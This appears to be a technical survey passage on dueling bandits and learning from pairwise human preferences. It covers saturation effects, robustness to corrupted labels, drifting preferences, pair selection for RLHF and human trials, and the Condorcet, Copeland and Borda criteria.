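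Large score gaps make it harder for a learner to compare two options through a third. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 6, 5 and 0. A learner that compares A directly with B needs about 20 comparisons to reduce its margin of error to 1, the difference between their scores. If it compares each of them only with C, it needs about 4,300 comparisons in total, because A and B both beat C nearly every time.

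### Choosing an opponent that avoids saturation

With thousands of possible answers, a learner can fit a reward function, which computes scores from features of the answers, instead of keeping a tally for every pair. Analyses of such learners usually start by limiting the errors in the predicted probabilities. They then divide by the slope of the curve to turn these into errors in the scores. If all scores lie between −B and B, score gaps can be as large as 2B, and a cautious analysis divides by the slope there. This multiplies the bound by

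κ = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)

which is about 9.5 for B = 1, 405 for B = 3 and 22,000 for B = 5. According to Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, several earlier algorithms for scores that depend linearly on d features have regret bounds of order κd√T. Regret here is the shortfall in score, not in the probability of winning.

The factor κ assumes that the learner keeps making the most lopsided comparisons possible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, designed an algorithm, SI-CDB, that moves away from them:

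1. Fit a reward function to all the answers so far, and choose the option with the highest score as the target.
2. Find all the other reward functions that fit the answers almost as well.
3. Give each possible opponent its current score plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is twice the largest improvement in its position relative to the target under any of these functions. Choose the opponent with the highest total.

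A poor option has a low score, and its bonus is also small once there is enough data to tell that it is poor. The learner therefore ends up comparing the target with options that are about as good, where the slope is close to 0.25.

The proof uses the weights in step 3, which ensure that the combined regret of the two options is at most the fitted function's error in estimating their score gap plus twice the error of the function that gave the opponent its bonus. If both errors are small, both options are nearly as good as the best one, so their scores are close to each other, where the curve is steep. The exponential factor applies only to rounds with large errors, and the number of such rounds grows only logarithmically with T.

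This argument requires both options to be good. Low weak regret isn't enough, because one of the options can still be poor, and comparing a good option with a poor one is almost useless for fitting the scores.

For linear scores, the bound is of order d√(BT) + d²B²κ², ignoring logarithms. The exponential factor κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with √T, but it appears squared in the other term. If we also ignore constants, then with ten features the new bound falls below κd√T only after about 30 trillion comparisons when B = 5, and after about 5 million when B = 2. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore shows that regret can grow in the long run without the exponential factor, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement in an annotation project of ordinary size if the scores cover a wide range.

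Ben Yahmed and colleagues separately removed the factor from the leading term with an algorithm called GINOP. It chooses both options together, maximising the sum of their estimated scores plus the uncertainty about the difference between them. For linear scores, its bound is of order d√T + κd³. With ten features, this falls below the older bound after about 10,000 comparisons, whatever the value of B. In simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had less regret than most existing methods and about the same as one that also avoids κ.

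They conclude that learning from comparisons can be as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This is true of how regret grows in the long run, but with B = 5 and ten features, the κd³ term remains larger for trillions of comparisons. Both algorithms also assume that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Answers that someone changes on purpose

If A beats B 55% of the time, randomly flipping 40% of the answers still leaves A ahead, winning about 51% of comparisons. But someone who changes only A's wins can reverse the majority by altering just over 5% of all answers. Researchers studying such attacks usually assume an adversary who can change at most C answers, and they measure regret by people's true preferences.

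No learner can avoid some extra regret. To make a gap of g look like a coin toss, the adversary has to turn A's wins into losses in a share g of the comparisons, so C changes can hide the gap for C/g comparisons. At an average regret of g/2 per comparison, the total is C/2 whatever the gap. For example, if the gap is 0.2, 100 changed answers can hide it for 500 comparisons, for a total regret of 50.

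Saha and Gaillard prove that changed answers add at most 2C to the regret bound of their algorithm, Versatile-DB, where C is the number of changes to the best option's results. An algorithm that Agarwal and colleagues published in 2021 has a bound with an extra term of order K²C/g, where K is the number of options and g is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. With 100 options and a smallest gap of 0.1, K²C/g is 100,000C. When no answers are changed, Versatile-DB's regret is at most of order K log T / g, where T is the number of comparisons. This bound has no K² term, unlike Relative UCB's.

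Versatile-DB runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, one to choose each option in the pair. Each copy's only feedback is whether its own option won, which it treats as its reward. The rewards also depend on what the other copy chooses, so they follow no fixed pattern, but the algorithm is designed for rewards that an adversary controls.

Counting random flips as an attack greatly overstates the harm they do. A 20% flip rate only multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 2.8, but counting the flips as corruption makes C grow in proportion to T. The bound then grows in proportion to T too, so it no longer guarantees that the learner improves. Corruption bounds don't help against systematic bias either. In the length example, the bias changed the winner in about 17% of comparisons, so C again grows in proportion to T, but in this case the learner does settle on the wrong option.

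*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proves a regret bound of order d(√T + C) for linear scores, plus a term for answers that arrive late. An earlier algorithm by Di and colleagues (2025) has the same bound when there are no delays. Oh's algorithm gives less weight to answers that seem unreliable, so that a few false ones can't move the scores far. Oh also proves that no algorithm can avoid a term of order dC. In a million comparisons, 1,000 false answers make this term as large as d√T, and 10,000 (1%) make it ten times as large.

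The learner needs to know the corruption budget in advance to set the weights as the proof requires. Oh's bound also assumes that the slope of the curve never falls below some fixed value, so saturation can still make its constants very large. According to Zhang and colleagues, a version of Di and colleagues' algorithm handles corrupted answers without the exponential factor in the leading term of its bound, but only for linear scores.

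### Preferences that change

In the hardest version of the problem, an adversary can replace the whole preference matrix in every round. Saha and Gaillard prove that Versatile-DB's expected regret is still at most 4√(KT) + 1 for K options and T rounds. With ten options and a million rounds, that is about 12,650, or 0.013 per round. Hilgendorf proves a bound of order √(KT log K) on weak regret, measured against the option with the highest average chance of winning. But when preferences are fixed and there is a Condorcet winner, Chen and Frazier's bounds on weak regret don't grow with T.

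These guarantees are weaker than they look because they compare the learner with the best single option over the whole period. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time in the first half, and B beats A 80% of the time in the second. A learner that shows A throughout has no regret relative to A or B, because the two halves cancel out. But it has a regret of 0.3 per round in the second half relative to a learner that switches to B halfway through.

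To keep up with changing preferences, a learner has to discard old answers. Suppose q(A,B) falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.4 over 10,000 comparisons. The average over all of them is 0.5, which looks like a tie. The last 1,000 give an estimate of about 0.41 with a margin of error of 0.03, which shows that B is now better. The last 50 are more up to date, but their margin of error is 0.14, too wide to show which is better.

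*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for settings that vary continuously, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards. In each round, the learner picks a random direction, compares the two settings a small distance δ on either side of the current one, and uses the answer to estimate which way to move. The two settings are nearly tied, so the learner can rely on the curve's slope at zero, which the method assumes is known. A learner that ignores random flips overestimates this slope and therefore takes steps that are too small, but on average they still go in the right direction.

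A smaller δ makes the estimates noisier, adding regret of order √T/δ, while a larger one makes them less accurate, adding regret of order δT. The two terms balance when δ is about T^(−1/4), for a total of order T^(3/4). If the best setting moves, the bound rises by a factor of √(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance it moves and D is the width of the space of settings. The learner doesn't need to know P. If the best setting crosses the whole space once, the bound rises by only about 40%. But if P grows at least as fast as √T, the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret per round falls towards zero.

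*Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) gives bounds for learners that see feedback on one option at a time. Ignoring the number of features, the bounds are of order P^(1/4)T^(3/4) for gradual drift and Γ^(1/3)T^(2/3) for Γ abrupt changes. Both also include a factor that grows as the link function flattens, so saturation can make changing preferences harder to track.

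## Which pairs should people be asked to compare?

A search engine needs to keep regret low, while a company that pays annotators needs as few comparisons as possible, and these goals can require different pairs. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.75, and A beats C with probability 0.7. A learner can rule out C as the best option by showing that either A or B beats it more than half the time. This takes 47 comparisons with A or 30 with B, by the earlier formula for 95% confidence, so the company should compare C with B. But the average regret per comparison is 0.2 for C with B and 0.1 for C with A. The total regret is therefore 6.0 with B and 4.7 with A, so the search engine should compare C with A.

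In some applications, trying out an option takes a lot of effort. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that methods for minimising the number of questions usually assume that a program can easily run many simulations between questions. But someone testing a robotic leg brace has to walk in every setting the learner tries, so Novoseller and colleagues minimise regret instead.

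### Interleaved search results

Interleaving search results, the original way to collect comparisons for dueling bandits, involves no fees. In team-draft interleaving, a common version, the program fills the page by taking results from two rankings in turn, tossing a coin before each round to decide which goes first. Suppose ranking 1 lists pages P, Q, R, S and ranking 2 lists Q, T, P, U. If ranking 1 goes first, the program takes P from ranking 1 and Q from ranking 2. If ranking 2 goes first in the next round, the program takes T from ranking 2 and then R from ranking 1, because Q is already on the page. The user sees P, Q, T, R. If she clicks on Q and T, ranking 2 wins the comparison.

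If both rankings had put Q first, the coin toss would have decided which ranking got the credit. This evens out over many users, but it makes each comparison noisier, and comparing two nearly identical rankings gives results that are close to random. According to Sui and colleagues, engineers use interleaving both to evaluate proposed changes to a ranking function and to train the function.

### A trial with paid judges

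Yan, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, studied comparisons made by paid judges. They wanted to find the best answers to each search query so they could test how high different search systems ranked them. Each judgment cost almost 36 cents.

An algorithm that chooses which passages people compare should meet three requirements. The number of comparisons should grow roughly in proportion to the number of options. The algorithm should tolerate ties, because two passages may be equally good. It should also rarely repeat a pair, because every repeat needs a new judge. Methods that compare two options repeatedly until one is clearly ahead do poorly on this last requirement, because close pairs would use up the supply of judges.

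Yan and colleagues first simulated 100 options with a budget of 1,000 comparisons. In every pair, the better option won 75% of the time. They ran each method 1,000 times.

| Method | Runs that found the best option | Comparisons used | Most judges needed for any one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 124 | 1,000 | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 108 | 1,000 | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 141 | 1,000 | 2–5 |
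| Repeated pruning | 502 | 599–759 | 2–5 |
| Repeated pruning with an extra final | 510 | 624–781 | 3–6 |

Clarke and colleagues published a method called repeated pruning in 2021, without a theoretical guarantee. It pairs each option with seven others at random, drops those that win less than half their comparisons, and repeats this until nine or fewer remain. It then compares every pair of the remaining options and picks the one with the most wins. Each round halves the number of options, so the total is about seven comparisons per original option.

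The best option in this simulation has a 7% chance of losing at least four of its seven comparisons in each round. Going from 100 options to nine or fewer usually takes four rounds, so about a quarter of runs drop the best option before the final. More comparisons per option in the early rounds would help with this, but an extra final can't fix it.

The table somewhat overstates how well pruning works. About half of the pruning runs without the extra final returned two or more options tied for best, and the table counts these runs as successes if the right option was among them. The budget was also too small for a confident answer, since comparing the best option with each of the 99 others 30 times would take 2,970 comparisons. In a second test, with two equally good options and 98 equally bad ones, Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits found at least one good option in 77% of runs, and pruning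 without the extra final did so in 76%.

Yan and colleagues then used pruning with real people, hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare passages for 50 search queries. Each query had between 5 and 130 passages. Each task mixed ten real pairs with three test pairs that had an obvious right answer, and they discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right. They collected 10,697 usable judgments for $3,830, while comparing every pair once would have taken at least 23,800 judgments.

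The data included an accidental test of how pruning handles ties. Many passages had exact copies in the same pool, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Among the queries that needed pruning, the winning passages had 12 copies. Nine of these reached the top five, and the other three dropped out even though they were identical to a winner.

The result depended on the judges. When new judges compared the same finalists in an extra final, the two finals shared a best passage for only 22 of the 50 queries. With up to nine good passages and one judgment per pair, a few different judgments can change the winner. Merging the two finals reduced ties, but it doesn't show how often a third final would agree.

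The trial shows that the method is affordable with human judges, but not that pruning beats other ways of choosing pairs. Yan and colleagues had planned to compare several algorithms with human judges, but dropped that plan after seeing the simulation results.

### Exoskeletons and spinal stimulation

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) looked for comfortable walking patterns, or gaits, for a robotic exoskeleton that moves the wearer's legs. Three able-bodied people each did 20 walks, with gaits chosen from 15 possible step lengths. After each walk except the first, they said whether they preferred that gait or the previous one. They compared only two gaits at a time because people found it hard to remember more. Using each gait in consecutive comparisons also saved walking, since 20 walks gave 19 comparisons. The walkers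 could also ask for a longer or shorter step.

The learner assumes that similar step lengths are similarly comfortable. It uses the answers so far to work out which curves could plausibly describe the person's score for each step length, then draws one of these curves at random and tries the step length with the highest score on it. The curves differ widely where the answers give little information, so the learner sometimes tries step lengths there. As answers accumulate, the curves become more alike and the learner settles on one region. This approach is called Thompson sampling.

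Afterwards, each person walked with the step lengths that the learner had scored highest, average and lowest, without being told which was which. All three people ranked them in the predicted order, which would happen by chance 1 time in 216. But this was an easy test, because the three gaits were chosen to be far apart in score.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to six settings, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. Ten values for each setting would give a million gaits, too many to score in every round. The learner therefore scores only the gaits on a random line through the gait it currently ranks highest, and those the person has already tried or suggested.

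Six able-bodied people each tried 30 gaits in about an hour. They then compared the gait the algorithm predicted they would like best with four random gaits, without knowing that the testing phase had begun. The predicted favourite won 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once.

These results don't show that choosing gaits adaptively helped, because nobody tried a set of randomly chosen gaits instead. If a person tried 30 random gaits and could reliably identify the best, that gait would beat a new random one 97% of the time. The participants also suggested improvements as they went, and such suggestions sped up learning in the researchers' simulations, so the comparisons may explain only part of the results.

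The trial supports learning separately for each person, because the step lengths that the learner chose ranged from 8.4 to 17.7 centimetres, almost the whole range available. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes a method that also learns from each wearer alone, so it doesn't need data from many people first.

*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) describes a more demanding check. After 12 comparisons, participants compared their preferred assistance pattern with an altered version of it, which is probably harder to beat than a random pattern.

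Sui and colleagues also describe a 2017 trial in which an algorithm chose electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries. The patients were able to stand bearing their full weight. This is evidence that the method can work in a clinic, but not that it works better than a doctor choosing the patterns, because the survey doesn't compare the two.

### When every prompt is different

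A language model answers a different prompt each time, so people may never compare the same two answers twice, and counting wins for each pair is useless. In the contextual dueling bandit problem, the best answer depends on the prompt. The learner receives a prompt and shows two answers to it, and a person picks the better one.

The learner can still use earlier comparisons if it describes answers by features that recur across prompts. In the simplest version, an answer to a given prompt has a list of features x, and its score is the weighted sum w·x, with the same weights w for every prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an answer with features x beats one with features y is

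σ(w·(x − y))

where σ is the logistic curve. A comparison therefore gives information only about features that differ between the two answers. If both are equally long, the result says nothing about whether people like long answers.

A common way to choose a pair is to show the best current guess against an uncertain challenger:

1. Estimate the weights from all the comparisons so far.
2. Score the possible answers to the new prompt, and take the highest-scoring one as the best guess.
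3. Drop any answer that is clearly worse than another.
4. For each remaining answer, calculate the margin of error of its score gap with the best guess. Show the answer with the largest margin as the challenger.

Suppose people have made 100 comparisons between answers that differed by one step in length, but only four between answers that differed in whether they included a worked example. Nearly even comparisons give a standard error of about 0.2 for the effect of length and 1.0 for the effect of an example. Three answers to a new prompt might then look like this:

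| Answer | Estimated score | Estimated gap below A | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, no example | 1.0 | | |
| B: medium length, no example | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| C: short, with an example | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.8 to 2.2 |

B is almost certainly worse than A, so the learner drops it. C is probably slightly worse than A but could be much better, so the learner asks people to compare A with C. After 20 such comparisons, the standard error for the effect of an example falls from 1.0 to about 0.4. The comparisons can come from 20 different prompts, and the result also applies to later prompts.

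Step 3 matters because the most uncertain answer may be one nobody would want. SI-CDB, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm from the previous section, handles this by adding the challenger's estimated score to its uncertainty.

### Uncertain pairs or random pairs?

If there are ten answers and only one has a worked example, a random pair includes that answer 20% of the time. Random selection would therefore need about five times as many comparisons as the rule above to learn as much about examples. With only three answers, a random pair would include it two thirds of the time, so the rule's advantage would be small.

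Random pairs are safer when the model's features are wrong. Suppose worked examples improve answers to maths questions but annoy people who ask for a recipe. A model with one weight for examples would average the two effects, and the learner might become confident in that average and stop choosing pairs that test it. Random pairs would keep producing comparisons that reveal the mistake.

Choosing pairs in large batches also reduces the advantage. If a developer sends out the 100 most uncertain pairs at once, they may all test the same feature, such as the use of worked examples. The first 20 would cut the standard error from 1.0 to 0.4, but the other 80 would only bring it down to 0.2. Spreading the batch across several uncertain features would be better.

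A developer who wants to rank all the options needs a different rule. For example, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes should give an accurate score to every model, not just the leader. Always including the leader would produce many lopsided comparisons with weak models. If two models' scores differ by 4, estimating that gap to within 0.5 takes about 870 direct comparisons. Comparing each with a third model whose score is halfway between takes about 590 in total, and also helps estimate the third model's score. These counts are correct only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it doesn't, the choice of pairs can change the scores.

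### Old data and new answers

Choosing pairs well can't help if the best answer isn't among the candidates. Suppose an old model answers a certain type of question in style A 60% of the time, in style B 39.9% of the time, and in style C 0.1% of the time, and that people would prefer C to either of the others 80% of the time. A developer generates two answers to each prompt and collects 1,000 comparisons. On average, only two of these are between C and another style, and there is a 14% chance that none are.

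The developer needs about 21 comparisons between C and another style to show with 95% confidence that C beats the others. Getting that many from the old model would take about 10,500 comparisons in total, nearly all of them between A and B or between two answers in the same style. If the developer could ask for answers in style C directly, about 21 would be enough.

A reward model may still score C, because C shares features with answers that people did compare. But that score is a guess, since C itself is untested. If the score is too low, training will steer the model away from the best style. Training will also steer the model towards any other rare style that the reward model overrates.

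Online RLHF reduces this problem by collecting new comparisons from the model as it changes. If the first round of training raises the share of style C to 5%, the next 1,000 comparisons will include about 95 between C and another style. But this depends on C doing well in the first round. With only two comparisons, C has a 36% chance of losing at least one, and the developer might conclude that it is no better than the others. Sampling from the latest model is therefore not enough, and the developer may also need to request unusual answers or take some from other models.

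It is less clear how many labels this saves in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that choosing questions adaptively makes RLHF more label-efficient, but they don't say how many labels it saves or whether people provided them. The source of the labels matters because a simulated judge that picks winners from a fixed score meets the learner's assumptions exactly, so an experiment with one shows that the selection rule works when those assumptions hold. To find out whether the rule saves money with human annotators, researchers would have to give one group the selected pairs and another group random pairs, then compare the resulting models at equal cost.

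An online learner may need fewer labels, but it has to generate new answers, retrain, and wait for annotators before choosing the next batch. A fixed data set avoids these delays, and other developers can reuse it. This makes it a reasonable choice when the old model already produces good answers often enough for people to compare them.

### How poor may the options be?

When real users compare answers, a learner that looks for informative pairs may show them two bad ones. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) limits how often this can happen by requiring the learner to do nearly as well as a trusted baseline, such as the model already in use.

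Deb and colleagues rate each answer by its probability of beating the best available answer to the same prompt, which is at most one half. They use probabilities because comparisons don't determine the constant in the scores, and so don't show how good an answer is in absolute terms. Each round adds the rating of the better of its two answers to the learner's total. At every point, that total must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline's would have been. With α = 0.05, the learner may fall up to 5% short.

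MaxInP-BC, an algorithm for linear scores, considers the answers that could still be the best and finds the two whose score gap is most uncertain. Before showing them, it calculates how far below the best answer they could be. If their average score is at most c below the best, the better of the two beats the best answer with probability at least 1/2 − c/4. The algorithm shows the pair only if doing so keeps its guaranteed total above the limit.

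Suppose the baseline has a 40% chance of beating the best answer. With α = 0.05, the learner needs an average of at least 0.38 per round. A pair with c = 0.4 guarantees at least 0.4, a surplus of 0.02. A pair with c = 1 guarantees only 0.25, a shortfall of 0.13, so the learner can't show that pair until it has built up enough surplus to cover the shortfall.

When the surplus is too small for the learner to show the pair it would otherwise choose, it shows the baseline's answer with an uncertain challenger. Because only the better answer counts, this is always allowed, and it adds at least 0.02 to the surplus in the example. After seven such rounds, the surplus is large enough to show the pair with c = 1. Showing the baseline's answer twice would be equally safe but would give the learner no information.

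Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm never breaks the limit and that the extra regret in their bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds. But with ten features, score gaps of up to 4, and the numbers above, the extra regret in the bound is about 300 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The simulations are more encouraging. Each ran for 10,000 rounds with 50 possible answers, α = 0.05, and a baseline better than most of the answers. The version without a limit fell to 84% of the baseline's total and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times that of the version without a limit. Always choosing the baseline's answer led to 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC.

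No people took part in these simulations. For MaxInP-BC, Deb and colleagues shrank the margins of error to 5% of their theoretical size, so the safety proof doesn't cover the version they tested. The learner also needs the baseline's chance of beating the best answer, or at least limits on it, which a developer would have to estimate first.

The limit suits a chatbot whose users can ignore the worse of two answers. It offers less protection to someone who has to read both, because the worse one can be very poor. And since the limit applies to the running total, it can allow a few pairs in which both answers are bad after a long series of good pairs. Deb and colleagues leave open how to guarantee that every pair meets the baseline's standard.

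## What counts as best when preferences form a cycle?

Regret and most of the algorithms so far rely on a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other. The matrix below has none, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Each entry is the probability that the option on the left wins.

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
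| **C** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The probabilities around the cycle add up to 2.1. A mixture of rankings can give a sum of at most 2, so some of these people would need to have cyclic preferences themselves. Slightly smaller gaps would bring the sum below 2 without removing the cycle.

If we measure regret against A, showing C twice in one round has a regret of −0.1, the gap of A over C, so a learner that always shows C has a total regret of −100,000 after a million rounds. If we measure against C instead, always showing B gives −300,000. Whichever option we measure against, the learner can get negative regret by showing the one that beats it, so low regret no longer means that the learner has found the best option.

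### Elimination on a three-option cycle

Interleaved Filter, which tests one candidate against all the others, would run like this if it started with A:

1. It compares A with B and with C in turn.
2. A's gap over B is twice the size of C's gap over A, so the result against B becomes clear first, after about a quarter as many comparisons. The learner drops B.
3. It keeps comparing A with C until C is clearly ahead. C becomes the candidate, and A is out.
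4. Only C remains, so the learner shows C against itself for the rest of the rounds.

The learner never compared C with B, which people prefer to C 80% of the time.

If the algorithm starts with B, it drops C and then replaces B with A. If it starts with C, it soon replaces C with B and also drops A, which was almost certainly behind C in the tally. The algorithm therefore returns the option that beats its starting candidate. Since it picks that candidate at random, it returns each option about a third of the time. More comparisons don't help, because sampling error doesn't cause the problem.

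Sequential elimination has the same weakness. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. Whichever option sits out the first match wins, so anyone who controls the order of the matches can choose the result. Beat the Mean, by contrast, always picks A. It eliminates C first because C has the lowest average, and A then beats B. But 60% of people prefer C to A, and the algorithm's output doesn't show this. None of these failures contradicts the earlier proofs, which assume that no such cycle exists.

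### Relative UCB without a Condorcet winner

Relative UCB, which Zoghi and colleagues introduced in 2013, needs only a Condorcet winner, but its logarithmic regret bound does not apply without one. If the data have ruled out every option as the Condorcet winner, the algorithm picks the first option at random from the whole set. It then chooses the opponent as usual, taking the option with the highest upper bound against the first.

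In the three-option cycle, this means A is compared with C, B with A, and C with B. Once the data are clear, the learner spends about a third of its time on each pair and never settles on one option. With more options, the random pick keeps selecting poor ones at a constant rate, so the regret from showing them grows in proportion to time.

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) reports this linear growth as an experimental result, not a theorem, from a simulation with five search-ranking functions and no Condorcet winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) calls the outcome of running Relative UCB or RMED in such cases "unpredictable".

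How often this matters depends on how people behave. In the 2013 simulations, over 97% of subsets of the ranking functions had a Condorcet winner. In 2015, Zoghi and colleagues used a different set of 136 functions and simulated users who read widely about a topic instead of looking for one good page. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew. Under the two other standard models of user behaviour, the full set of 136 had a Condorcet winner.

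### Copeland winners

A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of other options. There is always at least one, and if a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only Copeland winner. In the three-option cycle, each option beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners.

Because counting wins ignores their size, a small change in one probability can change the winner. Suppose that, among five options, A beats B and two others, B beats two, and no other option beats more than two. A beats B with probability 0.501. If that probability were 0.499, A would have two wins and B three, making B the sole Copeland winner. By the earlier formula, telling these cases apart takes about 1.8 million comparisons of A with B. In their 2018 survey, Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a remedy that treats any gap smaller than a chosen tolerance as undecided, though this leaves some options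 unranked.

Adding a copy of an option can also change the winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) describes a cycle of A, B and C in which all three beat every other option. If someone adds an exact copy of A, C gains a win because it beats the copy as well as A, while A and B gain none. C then has more wins than any other option, although people's preferences haven't changed. Exact copies occur in practice, for example in the pools of passages that Yan and colleagues gave to paid judges.

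Copeland regret measures how far the two options shown fall below the Copeland winner in the share of other options they beat. In the five-option example, A beats 75% of the others and B beats 50%. Showing B therefore incurs substantial regret, even though people barely prefer A to B.

Copeland Confidence Bound, one of two algorithms in the 2015 paper, adapts Relative UCB to this goal:

1. For each pair, calculate the highest and lowest win probabilities that the data still make plausible.
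2. Count how many others each option could plausibly beat, and pick a candidate with the highest count.
3. Choose an opponent whose result against the candidate is still unclear, often favouring one that has clearly beaten it before.
4. If every result is clear, show the candidate against itself.
5. Stop favouring an option as a candidate once the most it could beat is fewer than another option certainly beats.

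Step 3 lets the learner settle. Relative UCB keeps choosing C as the opponent for A because C beats A, whereas Copeland Confidence Bound stops doing so once it is clear that A loses to C.

The algorithm also avoids checking every pair. If a Copeland winner loses to L others, then L + 1 clear losses rule out an inferior option, and the algorithm records which opponents beat it. Suppose there are 100 options, with a cycle of three at the top that beats all the rest. Each of the three loses once, so two clear losses rule out any other option. In the long run, the algorithm has to keep testing at most about 500 of the 4,950 pairs.

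The regret bound is of order

(K² + (C + L)K log T) / Δ²

where C is the number of Copeland winners and Δ is a gap that leaves out many close contests between inferior options. In the full set of 136 ranking functions, using the smallest gap between any two options instead would make the bound 1,419 times as large. Even so, the bound is very loose. With 100 options, the cycle of three, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, its logarithmic term alone is about 1.4 million.

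The second algorithm in the paper, Scalable Copeland Bandits, removes the K² term. It compares an option with a random opponent until the winner is clear, then uses the results of these contests to estimate the share of opponents the option beats. This gives regret of order K log K log T when L is small, but it may waste many comparisons on two poor options that are nearly tied. The algorithm did much better than Copeland Confidence Bound in a simulation with 500 options and worse in one with five. A later algorithm in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* matches the lowest possible Copeland regret as T grows.

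### Borda winners

An option's Borda score is its average probability of winning against the others, and the Borda winner has the highest score. A Borda winner always exists, and its score reflects how large its wins are. But it can differ from the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner, with a score of 0.70 to A's 0.55.

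| Option | Borda score with all three | Borda score without C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70 | 0.45 |
| C | (0.45 + 0.05)/2 = 0.25 | |

A is the Condorcet winner, but B has a much higher Borda score because it does so well against C. Removing C gives A the higher Borda score, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. A developer could therefore change the Borda winner by adding or removing poor answers.

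Zoghi and colleagues argued in 2013 for seeking the Condorcet winner, because users prefer it in a direct comparison, so its record against other options doesn't matter. That is a good reason to choose A if B is the only serious alternative. But the same probabilities could come from a population in which 50% rank the options A, B, C, 5% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of 55% of people and the last choice of the other 45%, while only 5% put B last. Someone who wants an option that few people dislike has a reason to choose B.

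Any ordinary bandit algorithm can find a Borda winner. To test an option, the learner compares it with an opponent drawn at random from the others and records a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The option's average reward is its Borda score, so the Borda winner is the option with the highest average reward. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly best option this way grows only in proportion to K, and a nearly correct Borda ranking takes on the order of K log K comparisons. Neither result assumes anything about the preference matrix.

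Choosing opponents at random can still waste comparisons. Suppose two of 100 options tie with each other and have the same chance of beating each of the others except one, against which their chances differ by 0.2. Their Borda scores then differ by only 0.002. To estimate each score to within 0.001 with random opponents, the learner needs about 1.8 million comparisons per option. If that one opponent were known in advance, comparing each option with it about 180 times would be enough to tell the two apart. Jamieson and colleagues developed an algorithm in 2015 that looks for these informative opponents when only a few options are serious contenders.

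### Why Borda regret grows faster

Borda regret is the best Borda score minus the average score of the two options shown. Keeping it low is harder than finding the Borda winner, because the learner may have to keep showing options that earlier comparisons have shown to be poor. In the example above, comparing only A and B makes A look better. B is the Borda winner because of its record against C, so the learner has to show C too. Each comparison of B with C adds 0.225 to the regret, and each comparison of A with C adds 0.30.

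Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, use this to prove a lower bound on regret. In their example, half the options are good and half are poor. Options within the same half are evenly matched, and good options beat poor ones with probability 0.9, except for one good option that beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. Comparing two good options doesn't help identify the one with the higher win rate, so the learner has to compare good options with poor ones, which adds about 0.2 to its regret each time.

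Finding the special option takes on the order of K/ε² comparisons, and each adds a roughly constant amount of regret, so the regret from the search is also of order K/ε². If the learner keeps choosing another good option instead, it incurs regret proportional to ε in every round, or order εT in total. The two amounts are equal when ε is about (K/T)^(1/3), and the regret is then of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3).

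With a Condorcet winner, the regret from searching is only of order K/g, because each comparison of the best option with a close rival adds little regret. Choosing a rival instead leads to regret of order gT. When these two amounts are equal, the total is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms. With ten options and a million rounds, √(KT) is about 3,200, while K^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 21,500.

These rates assume the worst-case gap. For a fixed gap, both kinds of regret grow with log T, but Borda regret is of order K log T / Δ² instead of K log T / g, where Δ is the Borda winner's lead over the next-highest score. Saha and colleagues achieve the Borda rate with Borda-Confidence-Bound, which compares random pairs until one option's score is clearly the highest, then pairs that option with itself. Dropping poor options earlier wouldn't help, because the learner still needs them as opponents.

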